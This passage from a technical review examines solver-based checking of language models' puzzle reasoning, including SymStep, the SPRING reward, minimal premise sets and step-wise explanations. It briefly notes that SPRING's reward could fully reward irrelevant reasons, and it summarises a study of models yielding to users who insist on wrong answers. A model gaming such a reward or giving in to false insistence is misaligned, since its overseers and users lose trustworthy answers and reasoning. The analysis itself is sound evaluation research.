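| 2×3 | 8 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| 2×4 | 16 | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| 3×3 | 216 | 7 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| 3×4 | 1,296 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Total | | 28 of 35 (80%) | 34 of 35 (97%) |

With hints, the model solved seven puzzles it had failed without them, and failed one it had solved without them. If hints made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so this is suggestive but not strong evidence that hints help. On the paper's own set of 14 grid puzzles, the model solved 12 without hints and all 14 with them. On six scheduling puzzles, it solved five without hints and four with them, but six puzzles are too few to conclude anything.

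More than half of the 35 ZebraLogic puzzles have only two houses. *ZebraLogic* (2024), the post by Lin, Le Bras and Choi that announced the collection, includes a 2×3 puzzle with two clues: Eric lives directly left of the Tesla owner, and the horse is in the first house. Because there are only two houses, the first clue determines which name and which car belong to each house.

The selection may also favor easy puzzles. ZebraLogic has 160 puzzles of these four sizes. Usmanova and colleagues excluded those whose clues their program couldn't read and those for which it found more than one solution, but they don't say how many they excluded. Lin and colleagues generated every puzzle to have exactly one solution, so the program probably misread a clue when it found a second one. The 35 puzzles that remain may therefore be the ones with simpler wording.

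### The baselines of zero

Haiku solved none of the 35 puzzles when Usmanova and colleagues had it answer directly, and none when they told it to think step by step first. Both figures are hard to believe, because filling in the grids at random would solve between one and two of the 35 on average.

Weak models did much better in the tests by Lin and colleagues, whose "small" class covers the sizes of 29 of the 35 puzzles. In that class, Phi-3.5, with about 4 billion parameters, solved 19.4% of the puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B solved 39.4% and GPT-4o-mini solved 58.8%. The small Qwen3 model that Skaisgiris and colleagues tested solved nearly all of the class.

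An error in extracting the answers is a plausible cause, and the paper reports such an error for a larger model, Claude Sonnet. Sonnet scored zero on every baseline on ten puzzles because the extraction program handled only Haiku's short format and missed Sonnet's longer one. Usmanova and colleagues have corrected the program and say these baselines need to be measured again. The program doesn't affect SymStep's scores because SymStep takes its answers from the table.

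They treat Haiku's zeros as genuine, but there are reasons for doubt:

- The prompt for a direct answer specifies a format for the final grid, while the step-by-step prompt doesn't.
- Thinking step by step, Haiku solved none of the 14 grid puzzles but all eight arithmetic word problems, whose answers are much simpler to read.
- When Haiku had to review and revise its first answer, it solved four of the five hardest grid puzzles and none of the four easiest.

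None of this proves that the program misread Haiku's answers, but the zeros are too doubtful to measure how much SymStep helps.

Logic-LM, an earlier method in which the model translates the whole puzzle for a solver, also scored zero on the 14 puzzles. But Skaisgiris and colleagues adapted Logic-LM to ZebraLogic and solved 83% of the 1,000 puzzles with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. When a parsing error prevented any output, they left the result blank instead of recording a zero. A similar system, *Logic.py* (2025), solved 91.4%. These systems used different models and some harder puzzles, but they show that whole-puzzle translation can work on logic grids.

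### What the ablation says about checking

An ablation removes parts of a system to find out which ones matter. Usmanova and colleagues tested Haiku in four settings, running it three times on each of six of their own puzzles, for 18 attempts per setting.

| Setting | Solved | Average model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt, no SymStep | 0 of 18 | 1.0 |
| Contradiction checking only | 13 of 18 (72%) | 7.2 |
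| Hints only | 18 of 18 (100%) | 6.3 |
| Checking and hints | 18 of 18 (100%) | 6.5 |

The checker's rejections can't have caused the rise from 0% to 72%, because the model made no contradictory claims in that setting. For the same reason, reporting contradictions made no difference in the runs with hints.

Under SymStep, unlike under the ordinary prompt, the model also made one claim at a time, the program filled in forced values, and the final answer came from the table. If the zero is partly due to misread answers, taking the answer from the table could by itself account for much of the rise. Separating these effects would require another setting in which the model states one claim per turn and gets no feedback from the table.

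In the "hints only" condition, too, the table ran in the background and supplied the hints. The program withheld only its reports of contradictions. The ablation therefore compares kinds of feedback and doesn't show how well hints would work without a table.

The perfect scores also make the zero baseline harder to accept. The model can't withdraw an accepted claim, so every claim accepted in those 36 attempts must have been true. Unless the hints drew on the clues, Haiku worked out what followed from the clues by itself, yet it supposedly never solved the same puzzles with an ordinary prompt. Usmanova and colleagues attribute the ordinary prompt's failures to contradictions that build up unnoticed. Stating one claim at a time might prevent these, but the ablation doesn't test that explanation.

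The paper attributes the five failures with checking alone to the model repeating itself without settling anything new. Hints solve that problem by directing the model to a particular unknown. An appendix attributes the remaining failures on hard puzzles to a different cause: the program accepted claims that were consistent but false. The paper doesn't count such claims, so readers can't tell how often this happened.

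Checking had no errors to catch on the six small puzzles in the ablation, so the result does not show that checking is useless. Usmanova and colleagues expect it to matter more on larger puzzles, where the model should make more mistakes. One could measure its value by inserting false claims at different points in a solution and counting how many the program rejects. Under the published rules, the program could never reject the first claim about any attribute, because every value is still possible at that point. In a puzzle with three attributes, a model could start with three false claims, one about each attribute, and the program would accept them all.

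## Checking that each claim follows from the whole puzzle: SPRING

SPRING, a training method that Ali and colleagues published in September 2026, can reject many of the false claims that SymStep accepts. It gives Z3 the puzzle's clues as well as its grid rules, so Z3 can test whether a claim follows from them together. These tests help score the model's reasoning during training, but the trained model solves puzzles without Z3.

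### A sentence and a formula for each step

For a logic-grid puzzle, the model must translate the clues into formulas, write out its reasoning, and give the final grid. The reasoning alternates between English sentences and formulas. In the formulas, every name or value stands for the number of the house it belongs to. For example, "Bob lives in the house where tea is served" becomes Bob == tea, and "Alice lives immediately to the left of the cat owner" becomes Alice + 1 == cat.

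Z3 classifies each formula *z* using three sets of statements:

- D, the grid rules, under which each value belongs to exactly one house
- C, the clues
- P, the formulas from earlier steps, leaving out any that were contradictory

| Type of step | What Z3 has to find |
|---|---|
| Valid | D, C and *z* are satisfiable together; D, C and ¬*z* are not |
| Tautological | D and ¬*z* are unsatisfiable, so the grid rules alone imply *z* |
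| Novel | *z* is valid and not tautological; D, P and ¬*z* are satisfiable together; *z* is not equivalent to any clue |
| Contradictory | D, C, P and *z* are unsatisfiable |

The test for novelty leaves out the clues. Every valid step follows from the clues and grid rules, so no valid step would count as novel if the test included the clues. Without them, a step is novel if it draws something from the clues that earlier steps haven't established.

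One of the paper's own examples has three houses. Alice, Bob and Carol each have a different pet (cat, dog or fish) and a different drink (tea, coffee or juice). There are six clues:

1. The cat's house is the next one to the right of Alice's.
2. Bob is the tea drinker.
3. Tea is the drink in house 2.
4. The fish belongs to Carol.
5. Whoever has the dog drinks coffee.
6. Coffee is not Bob's drink.

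In the solution, Alice is in house 1 with the dog and coffee, Bob is in house 2 with the cat and tea, and Carol is in house 3 with the fish and juice. Suppose a model writes these formulas in order:

| Formula | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bob == 2 | Valid, novel | It follows from clues 2 and 3 |
| Alice != 3 | Valid, novel | Clue 1 requires a house to the right of Alice's |
| Alice != Bob | Tautological | Two people never share a house |
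| Alice == 1 | Valid, not novel | The first two formulas leave only house 1 |
| tea == 2 | Valid, not novel | It repeats clue 3 |
| Bob == coffee | Contradictory | It breaks clue 6 |
| cat == 2 | Valid, novel | It follows from clue 1, now that Alice is in house 1 |

A person would probably count "Alice is in house 1" as progress, but it doesn't count as novel. It would have been novel if the model had written it without first writing "Alice is not in house 3". Breaking the deduction into two steps makes it easier to follow but doesn't add a novel step. The paper doesn't specify whether the novelty score is the number of novel steps or their share of all steps. If it is their share, it discourages a model from spelling out its reasoning.

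### In a puzzle with one solution, "valid" means "true"

Ali and colleagues check that the translated clues of each ZebraLogic puzzle have exactly one solution. Entailment is a weak test when a puzzle has only one solution, and a short proof establishes how weak it is.

Suppose the puzzle's only solution is S, and a formula *z* is true in S. To test whether *z* is valid, Z3 searches for a way to satisfy D, C and ¬*z* together. The search fails because only S satisfies D and C, and ¬*z* is false in S. S does satisfy D, C and *z* together, so *z* is valid.

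Now suppose that *z* is false in S. By the same argument, nothing satisfies D, C and *z* together, so *z* is contradictory. Every formula about the puzzle is therefore either valid or contradictory, which leaves no category for a claim that the model has guessed.

The paper's counts fit this result. Ali and colleagues count the valid and contradictory formulas in traces (the model's written reasoning) for four puzzles, under three versions of the reward. Ten of the twelve traces contain formulas that the program could read, and in all ten, the valid and contradictory formulas add up to the total.

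A valid claim is therefore true, whatever reason the model gives for it. A model could solve the three-house puzzle without writing any reasoning and then list Alice == 1, Bob == 2, cat == 2, dog == 1, coffee == 1 and juice == 3. All six formulas are valid and novel, and with the grid rules they determine the whole solution, but the list gives no reason for any of them.

*Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (2025) gives a real example of a true claim with a bad reason. A Llama model correctly inferred that Dana has the edible plants. It reasoned that the person with the hot dogs would otherwise have to have succulents, which it called impossible, but the puzzle's constraints don't support this. SPRING's validity test would still pass the claim. The model then gave Dana the succulents in its final grid. SPRING would detect that switch, because it also checks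 whether the steps and the final grid can all be true together.

Human annotators and language-model graders can label such steps separately. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of errors in puzzle solving, labels a flawed premise "fortuitous correctness" when it happens to lead to a correct conclusion. Z3 can't make this distinction in SPRING because the formula contains only the conclusion. Detecting the flaw would require testing the conclusion against its cited premises, as in the line-by-line comparisons with Z3's proofs.

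The proof doesn't apply to every puzzle in the study. Ali and colleagues also use AR-LSAT, a set of questions from the US law school admission test. The rules in these questions often allow several arrangements, and only the answer has to be unique. If a statement is true in one arrangement and false in another, the rules neither imply it nor exclude it. Validity is therefore more informative for these questions, but the paper reports reasoning quality only for ZebraLogic.

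As with the Hitori refutations, the validity test rejects sound steps that rest on a false assumption. One of the paper's examples is a Knights and Knaves puzzle, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The printed solution assumes that A is a knight and infers that B is a knave. Ali and colleagues call this inference valid under the assumption, but B is actually a knight, so Z3 would mark the inference as contradictory.

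### What Z3 leaves unchecked

Z3 doesn't check the English sentence beside the formula. Suppose the model writes "Carol owns the fish, so Bob lives in house 2", followed by Bob == 2. The formula is valid even though the fish has nothing to do with where Bob lives. The result would be the same if the sentence put Bob in house 3. The format score only requires sentences and formulas to alternate.

The clues that Z3 uses are the model's own translation, which Ali and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Suppose the model reverses the first clue and writes cat + 1 == Alice, which puts Alice immediately to the right of the cat owner. The translated puzzle still has exactly one solution:

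| House | Person | Pet | Drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carol | Fish | Juice |
| 2 | Bob | Cat | Tea |
| 3 | Alice | Dog | Coffee |

Z3 would now mark the false claim Alice == 3 as valid and the true claim Alice == 1 as contradictory. The check for a single solution would not reveal the mistake; only comparing the final grid with the answer key would.

The prompt itself encourages a similar error by instructing the model to translate "There is one house between Eric and the bird keeper" as Eric + 2 == bird_keeper, which puts Eric on the left. The English clue allows either order, and Lin and colleagues describe this type of clue without specifying an order. If the bird keeper is on the left in the real solution, the translated clue is false. The prompt also fixes the order for clues with two houses in between, although it correctly allows both orders for "next to each other". Ali and colleagues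 don't mention the problem or say whether their program corrects it.

### The reward

SPRING trains a model by reinforcement learning. The model writes eight responses to each puzzle, a program scores them, and training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. The score combines several signals:

```
base    = 0.15 × parsed + 0.10 × format + 0.60 × accuracy
process = 0.40 × novelty + 0.30 × consistency − 0.15 × contradictions
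reward  = base + (0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy) × process
```

"Parsed" is 1 if the program can read the model's output, and "format" is 1 if sentences and formulas alternate as required. "Accuracy" compares the final answer with the answer key. For ZebraLogic, it is 1 only if the whole grid is right. "Consistency" measures whether the steps fit the model's final answer. If the translated clues contradict one another, the model gets only the base reward.

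If every signal ranges from 0 to 1, the highest possible reward is 1.55 for a correct answer and 0.60 for a wrong one. Validity has no separate term and affects the reward only because a step must be valid to count as novel. The formula doesn't measure whether a step's reason supports its claim, so a model could get the full 1.55 even if every reason were irrelevant.

### Effects on accuracy

Ali and colleagues trained four fairly small open models and tested them on 700 ZebraLogic puzzles, 230 AR-LSAT questions and 700 Knights and Knaves puzzles. For comparison, they trained the same models by rewarding only readable output and correct answers. The table gives the percentage solved, using the better of two prompts for the answer-only models.

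| Model | ZebraLogic, answer-only | ZebraLogic, SPRING | AR-LSAT, answer-only | AR-LSAT, SPRING | Knights and Knaves, answer-only | Knights and Knaves, SPRING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.6 | 54.0 | 35.7 | 47.0 | 73.6 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.3 | 73.7 | 66.5 | 72.2 | 76.6 | 88.7 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 49.0 | 55.7 | 29.1 | 34.3 | 81.4 | 89.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.9 | 77.9 | 67.3 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 93.1 |

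SPRING did better in all twelve comparisons, by 5 to 16 percentage points. Its results over three runs had standard deviations of about one point or less, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

The improvements over untrained models are larger but harder to interpret. With the ordinary English prompt, untrained Qwen3-4B-Thinking got 24.00% of ZebraLogic puzzles right and 24.00% of individual cells. A model that made ordinary logical mistakes would normally get many cells right in the puzzles it failed. The equal figures suggest that the untrained model usually gave either a correct grid or no readable grid, perhaps because it reached the output length limit. Training may have helped partly by teaching the model to finish its answer in the required format.

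The novelty reward accounts for much of SPRING's advantage on ZebraLogic. Without it, three of the four models solved fewer of these puzzles than their answer-only versions did. Qwen3-1.7B had the largest drop, from 54.0% to 19.3%. Checking for contradictions and agreement with the final answer alone therefore did not reliably improve accuracy.

### What happened to the reasoning

Ali and colleagues also examined the traces that Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote for ZebraLogic. They compared full SPRING with a version without the novelty reward and a version with neither the novelty reward nor the penalty for contradictions.

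| Measure | SPRING | No novelty reward | Neither novelty reward nor contradiction penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 73.7% | 61.4% | 66.1% |
| *Solved puzzles* | | | |
| Average steps | 22.4 | 35.2 | 34.8 |
| Share of formulas readable | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Share of readable formulas valid | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| *Failed puzzles* | | | |
| Average steps | 9.4 | 49.1 | 11.2 |
| Share of formulas readable | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
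| Share of readable formulas valid | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Contradictions per 100 steps | 0.46 | 6.77 | 2.52 |

These step counts appear to include both sentences and formulas, since the published SPRING traces have exactly twice as many steps as readable formulas. If so, the novelty reward shortened the average solved trace from about 18 sentence-formula pairs to 11.

On solved puzzles, validity was 0.98 without the novelty reward and 0.99 with it. A model that has found the solution can easily write true statements about it, so validity was already close to its maximum. It could have stayed there whether the model's reasons improved, worsened or didn't change.

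The solved traces shortened from 35.2 steps to 22.4. The model may have stopped repeating itself, which would help a reader, or it may have started leaving out deductions that a reader needs. Z3's results can't show which happened, because Z3 accepts a true claim whether or not the trace includes the deductions leading to it.

The traces may omit deductions. On puzzles with four houses and six attributes, which have a grid of 24 cells, SPRING's model solved 69% but wrote only about five novel steps per puzzle. Formulas that restate clues don't count as novel, so they could account for some of the gap. Qwen3-4B-Thinking is also designed to reason at length before it answers, so it may have solved the puzzle before it wrote the steps that Z3 scored.

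The failed puzzles provide better evidence that the novelty reward changed what the model wrote. Without the reward, the model produced long traces in which 18% of the readable formulas were false under its own translation of the clues. One trace put Eric in house 2 and later put Arnold there. With the full reward, about 1% were false. Any readable formula that isn't valid must be contradictory, so the contradiction rate can be estimated from the other figures in the table to within about a quarter of a percentage point and is not separate evidence of improvement.

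The model could also get the grid wrong even when nearly all its formulas were valid. On failed puzzles, its traces averaged fewer than five formulas, so it may have stopped before reaching the hard part. It may also have reasoned correctly from a mistranslated clue.

The study is therefore good evidence that rewarding novel deductions helps small models solve more puzzles and make fewer false statements when they fail. It doesn't directly show whether the reasons support the conclusions, because nobody rated the English sentences. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that their signals don't capture the quality of an explanation.

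Another study suggests that a model's accuracy can far exceed how often it reasons soundly. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Knights and Knaves with a reward for correct answers. The model answered 94% to 99.8% of the puzzles correctly, depending on the number of characters, but a language model judge rated only 48% to 69% of its responses as both correct and soundly reasoned.

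Chen and colleagues then required each step to list the premises it depended on and had a prover check that the conclusion followed from them. The share judged correct and sound rose to between 81% and 91%, while accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. The judge can make mistakes, and the formulas may not cover everything in the written reasoning. Still, given these results, we can't safely infer from SPRING's accuracy that its explanations are sound.

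### ZebraLogicReasoner

*ZebraLogicReasoner* is a research tool that applies a similar check to existing models without training them. It gives a model logic-grid puzzles, converts the response into structured reasoning steps, and uses Z3 to check both the steps and the final answer. It can also generate puzzles with counterfactual or irrelevant information to test whether this disrupts the model's reasoning.

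According to its description, the tool checks whether each step "stays consistent with the symbolic solution". In a puzzle with one solution, a claim is consistent with that solution exactly when it is true, so this check would miss the same kind of error as SPRING's validity test. The description also mentions checking transitions between steps, which might reveal unsupported inferences, but doesn't define that check. The developers have not yet published the accompanying paper.

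## Choosing among several valid proofs: minimal premise sets and step-wise explanations

Comparing an explanation with a reference proof tests the explanation's reasons, which SPRING's validity test does not do. But a valid explanation may follow a different proof from the one the solver printed, as the explanation of r5c4 did, so a fair comparison has to allow for several proofs.

### Two unrelated arguments for one Sudoku cell

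A 4×4 Sudoku uses the digits 1 to 4 and has 2×2 boxes. Suppose the player knows these digits and wants to fill the cell marked "?":

```
?  1  2  3
.  .  .  4
.  4  .  .
.  .  .  .
```

The answer is 4, and two arguments with no premise in common prove it.

- *The row argument.* Row 1 already contains 1, 2 and 3. The premises are the rule for row 1 and those three digits.
- *The box argument.* The top left box needs a 4. Row 2 already has one, which rules out the box's bottom two cells. Column 2 already has one, which rules out the two cells on the right. The premises are the rules for the box, row 2 and column 2, together with the two 4s.

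The premises of each argument form a minimal premise set, meaning that together they prove the deduction, but would not if any one were removed. Without the 1 in row 1, for example, the row argument would leave both 1 and 4 possible.

A minimal premise set can be larger than another valid set. The box argument has five premises and the row argument has only four, but the box argument is still minimal because removing any of its premises breaks it. A third minimal set combines parts of both arguments: the rules for the box and row 2, the 4 in row 2, and the 1 in the box's top right cell.

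Some problems have far more alternatives. In *LogicGraph*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 900 short word problems, each with 2 to 19 minimal premise sets. In *HOLogicBench*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) listed the minimal derivations for 1,379 questions about legal and expenses rules and found an average of 192 per question. Derivations include intermediate results, so several can use the same premise set. These figures don't carry over to Hitori, but they show how unfair it can be to treat a single proof as the only right one.

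### Explaining a puzzle in small steps

Bogaerts, Gamba and Guns (2020), in *A framework for step-wise explaining how to solve constraint satisfaction problems*, used minimal premise sets to explain the solutions of logic-grid puzzles. Each step of their explanations derives new facts from as few constraints and earlier facts as possible. Their program works as follows:

1. Find every new fact that follows from the constraints and the facts known so far.
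2. For each one, add its negation and have a solver extract a minimal unsatisfiable subset, a set of statements that can't all be true but could be if any one were dropped.
3. Take the negated fact out of that subset. What remains is a minimal premise set for the fact.
4. Give each candidate a cost and present the cheapest, along with anything else that follows from the same premises.
5. Add the new facts to the known ones and start again.

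The third step works because the puzzle has a solution, so every contradictory subset must include the negated fact. Proof staging in the Hitori study uses a similar loop but ranks candidates by proof length.

Each step gets a penalty of one point for each earlier fact it uses and five for each constraint, plus a base penalty. The base penalty is zero for a step that uses a single built-in rule, such as "each person chose exactly one sauce", 100 for a step that combines several built-in rules without a clue, and 100 per clue for any other step. The program therefore fills in everything that follows easily from the grid before using another clue. Bogaerts and colleagues based these weights on their observations of how the puzzles work and did not test them on readers.

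They ran the program on nine puzzles from a booklet and a harder puzzle about pasta dishes that came from someone who had got stuck on it. The explanations had 83 to 122 steps. Only 15% to 23% of the steps in each puzzle used a clue, and no step had to combine two clues.

Some steps were still hard to follow, although they contained no unnecessary premise. In the pasta puzzle, one step derives that farfalle doesn't cost $8. It uses the clue that whoever ordered rotini paid $8 more or $8 less than Damon, and three earlier facts: Damon didn't eat farfalle, and neither capellini nor tagliolini costs $16. For steps like this, the program adds a refutation:

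1. Suppose farfalle costs $8. Damon didn't eat it, so he didn't pay $8.
2. Farfalle then doesn't cost $16, and neither do capellini and tagliolini, so rotini does.
3. With rotini at $16, the clue requires Damon to have paid $8, which contradicts the first line.

Each line of the refutation must be easier than the step it explains. The program found such a refutation for every step that combined a clue with built-in rules. A minimal premise set shows what the conclusion depends on, but the reader may still need the intermediate results to see why it follows.

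The program took between 15 minutes and a few hours per puzzle. It was also not guaranteed to find the premise set with the lowest difficulty score, because standard solver methods stop at any set from which no premise can be removed. *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (Gamba, Bogaerts and Guns, 2023) presents a follow-up method that searches directly for the lowest-scoring set.

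Some evidence suggests that people also reason from small premise sets. *Using Small MUSes to Explain How to Solve Pen and Paper Puzzles* (Espasa, Gent and colleagues, 2021) compared explanations built from small unsatisfiable subsets with published solving guides for a range of puzzles. The strategies closely matched 89% of the time on average.

### Converting a solver's proof into a step-wise explanation

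Searching for a new minimal set at every step is slow. Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues (2025), in *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations*, started instead from the proof that a certifying solver writes while it works. Such a proof is quick to produce, but it is meant for a machine. They convert it in five stages:

1. Remove every step whose result mentions a variable that the encoding added. Later steps that relied on it cite its reasons instead.
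2. Replace each of the solver's constraints with the user's rule it came from. "These two cells differ", for example, becomes "all the digits in this row differ".
3. Discard steps that nothing later depends on.
4. Remove results that link several variables, so that each remaining step states something about just one. A puzzle solver could then mark it on the grid.
5. Merge steps that have the same reasons.

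The premises of each step can then be minimised locally or globally. Local minimisation only removes premises that the step doesn't need. Global minimisation searches all the rules and earlier results for the premise set with the fewest rules.

One of the paper's examples is a timetable that can't work. Four tasks, *a* to *d*, must each start between time 0 and time 6. Task *a* takes 3 units and must finish before *b* starts, while *c* takes 4 units and must finish before *d* starts. Tasks *a* and *c* share one machine, and *b* and *d* share another. The solver's proof has 14 lines, some of them about added variables that record which task runs first on a machine. Conversion reduces it to five steps, and global minimisation to three:

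1. Task *b* starts by time 6, so *a* starts by time 3.
2. If *c* ran before *a*, then *a* couldn't start until time 4. So *a* runs first, and *c* starts at time 3 or later.
3. Task *d* then can't start before time 7, which is too late.

Minimisation removed a detour through the second machine, which the argument doesn't need.

Bleukx and colleagues tested the method on problems with no solution, including 100 Sudokus in which they had planted a wrong digit. The explanation had to show why the grid couldn't be completed. Conversion without further minimisation was about 100 times faster than the best earlier method, and even the slowest version was at least 10 times faster. But the Sudoku explanations were longer and had harder steps:

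| Method | Average number of steps | Average number of rules in the hardest step |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 37.2 | 1.2 |
| Conversion only | 85.9 | 7.5 |
| Conversion and local minimisation | 82.0 | 4.2 |
| Conversion and global minimisation | 62.6 | 3.4 |

The paper describes its best version as similar in quality to the earlier method. This is true on the scheduling problems, where the two averaged 2.2 and 2.1 steps, but its Sudoku explanations were about two-thirds longer. The average for the hardest step is less worrying because a few bad cases raised it, and more than half of the explanations never needed more than one rule in a step.

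Local minimisation cut the hardest Sudoku step from 7.5 rules to 4.2 using only premises the proof already cited, so many of those premises were unnecessary. Z3 is a different solver, but its proofs may also include unnecessary premises. If so, an explanation that omits a premise from the reference proof could still be complete, and a checker should test this before marking the premise as missing.

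The conversion might also help with Hitori's connection rule, though Bleukx and colleagues did not try Hitori. Removing the pointer variables and citing the rule itself could leave a single step: these cells are shaded, so those four are cut off. Pacheco and colleagues currently show this with a picture.

### The smallest explanation is often not the preferred one

Counting premises treats a digit on the grid and a rule as equally hard to take in. In *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025) compare two explanations of the same cell in a 9×9 Sudoku. The first uses four digits and three rules. The second uses one rule and the eight digits already in the cell's box. They consider the second easier to understand, even though it has nine premises and the first has seven.

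They tried to learn such preferences from people's choices. Their program describes each explanation by a list of counts, such as how many digits come from the cell's own row and how many rules don't involve the cell at all. A person picks the better of two explanations, and the program adjusts the weight of each count accordingly. In MACHOP, the new version of the method, the second explanation must be better than the first on at least one of these counts, since otherwise the choice would be obvious. The program also favors pairs that differ on counts that seem important or that it has rarely tested.

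Thirty people each judged around 400 pairs in 45 to 90 minutes. To test what the program had learned, Foschini and colleagues used a new Sudoku with 56 steps. At each step, participants chose between the smallest explanation and one based on the weights the program had learned for them.

| Pairs used for learning | Chose the MACHOP explanation | Chose the smallest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.2% | 52.2% |
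| 30 | 70.7% | 10.8% |
| 50 | 72.6% | 13.2% |

In the remaining cases, participants had no preference. An older learning method did worse, with 44.8% after 30 pairs and 38.8% after 50. After 30 pairs, individual participants chose the MACHOP explanation between 30% and 91% of the time.

The weights were specific to each person, so the study doesn't provide a better formula for everyone. It also measured which explanations people liked, not which ones they understood or could check correctly. Still, it is good evidence against choosing a reference proof by size alone or marking an explanation down for being longer than the proof.

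### Counting the clues needed to refute a claim

A checker may also need to know how difficult a step is. A useful measure comes from a study of something else, how often language models give in when a user insists on a wrong answer. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, measured how hard each wrong answer was to refute by counting clues. For a false claim *a* about a puzzle with clues C, the measure is

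min_k(*a*) = the size of the smallest subset of C that contradicts *a*

The rule that each value belongs to exactly one house is always available and doesn't count.

One of their puzzles has three houses and five clues. The claim that the Swede's color is red has a count of 1, because one clue says the Swede's color is white. The claim that the Dane owns the dog has a count of 4, because a solver found four clues that together refute it and confirmed that none of the ten sets of three clues does.

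Yang and colleagues tested eight models with their reasoning modes turned off. After three rounds of insistence, the models had adopted the false answer in 6.4% of conversations when one clue refuted it and 48.0% when refuting it took 12 or 16 clues. The puzzles in the second group were also larger, with up to 33 clues in total, which could explain part of the increase. But every model adopted the false answer less often, by 7 to 43 percentage points, on one-clue questions about the same puzzles. With reasoning set to maximum, the two models tested never adopted the false answer on a puzzle.

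One could grade a true claim, such as "the Dane owns the cat", by counting the clues needed to refute its negation. Proving this claim takes at least as many clues as refuting "the Dane owns the dog", because any clues that prove the Dane owns the cat also rule out the dog. In Hitori, one could count rule clauses instead, which gives 3 for the middle cell of the row 3 5 3. These counts would be a firmer basis for separating "trivial" steps from "complex" ones than position in the solution, which the Hitori study used.

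The number of clues used can differ from the number of inferences, because an argument may use one clue several times or need many small inferences to combine two clues. The count also starts from the original clues, so a simple last step of a long argument would get a high count. To grade a single step, the checker should take earlier results as given and count only what the step adds.

### Giving a model the full proof or only the premises

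If a minimal premise set contains everything a conclusion depends on, a model might be able to explain the conclusion without the rest of the proof. Jobanputra and colleagues tested this in a 2026 extension of ProofTeller, their benchmark of proofs about cells, recipes and drone flights. GPT-4.1-mini and Mistral-3.2-24B wrote short messages for a particular reader, once from the full proof and once from only a minimal set of statements that implied the conclusion. Seven experts then compared the two versions.

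| Subject | Full proof better | Premises alone better | Tied or no majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 17.5% | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Recipes | 20.0% | 17.5% | 62.5% |
| Drones | 82.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% |

In the drone example, the model with the full proof warned that the drone might crash into a rock, a danger identified in the proof's intermediate results. The model with only the premises reported a drone moving at high speed near a rock at position x9y13, so the pilot would have to work out the danger.

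In the biology example, the intermediate results made the message worse. The model wrote that the cells model glioblastoma, a type of cancer, when it was given the premises, but it wrote only "cancer models" when it was given the proof, because the later steps had replaced the specific disease with the general category. The detail may have been lost because the models tend to use steps near the end of a proof.

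The drone results are the closest published evidence on whether the proofs helped in the Hitori study. They don't settle the question, because the drone messages were meant to be about 20 words long, whereas a Hitori explanation has to present the whole argument. They do suggest that intermediate steps matter when the conclusion is far removed from the raw facts.

### Three ways to score an explanation

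A checker could require an explanation to match one reference proof, with the same premises and intermediate results. It could instead accept any explanation whose premises together form a minimal premise set for the conclusion. Or it could require only local support, meaning that each step follows from the premises it cites.

The second option doesn't require listing all the minimal sets. One call to the solver tests whether the premises prove the conclusion, and one more call per premise tests whether the conclusion still follows without that premise.

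The table applies the three rules to six explanations of why the top left cell of the 4×4 Sudoku is 4. The reference proof is the row argument.

| Explanation | Matches the reference proof | Cites a minimal premise set | Has local support | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 already has 1, 2 and 3. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Valid |
| Row 2 has a 4, so the box's bottom cells aren't 4. Column 2 has a 4, so its right-hand cells aren't. | No | Yes | Yes | Valid |
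| Column 2 has a 4, so the box's bottom cells aren't 4. Row 2 has a 4, so its top right cell isn't. | No | Yes | No | Reasons swapped |
| Row 1 already has 1, 2 and 3, and row 2 has a 4. | No | No | Yes | Valid, with an irrelevant premise |
| The other cells in column 1 are 1, 2 and 3. | No | No | Yes | Premise not established |
| It follows from the rules and the digits in the grid. | No | No | Yes | Explains nothing |

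Matching against one proof rejects all the bad explanations here, but it also rejects the box argument. It can still accept bad explanations in other cases. If the box argument were the reference, a checker that only compared lists of premises and results would accept the explanation with the swapped reasons, because it contains everything on both lists. A checker that only looked for missing content would accept false additions.

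Comparing wording is even less informative than comparing logic. In Wu and colleagues' tests on *HOLogicBench*, the average similarity between a model's text and the reference derivations stayed between 0.73 and 0.75 for all 16 model configurations, although their accuracy ranged from 45% to 66%.

Accepting any minimal premise set avoids wrongly rejecting the box argument but misses errors between the premises and the conclusion. The Hitori explanation for r1c2 would pass because it uses all five of the proof's rule clauses, which form a minimal set, even though its final contradiction doesn't follow. This kind of error may be common. In *LogicGraph*, Wu and colleagues found that models often invented intermediate results to force a connection to the required conclusion.

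A check for local support catches the swapped reasons, but on its own it accepts the last three explanations in the table. A checker can also require every premise to be a rule, a known fact or the result of an earlier step, which rejects the claim about column 1. It can limit how many rules or clues one step may combine, which rejects the appeal to "the rules and the digits". For the remaining explanation, it can flag premises that a step doesn't need, without calling the step wrong.

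The evaluation method for *LogicGraph* comes close to this. It checks each step against its cited premises, then whether the conclusion follows from the given premises the solution used. Its verdicts matched human experts' on 98.8% of steps and 95.2% of whole proofs. Language models that graded the same solutions with a reference answer reached at most 87% and 84%. Local support with these additional checks is therefore the best basis for a verdict.

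## Turning explanation sentences into formulas: VeriCoT and studies of mistranslation

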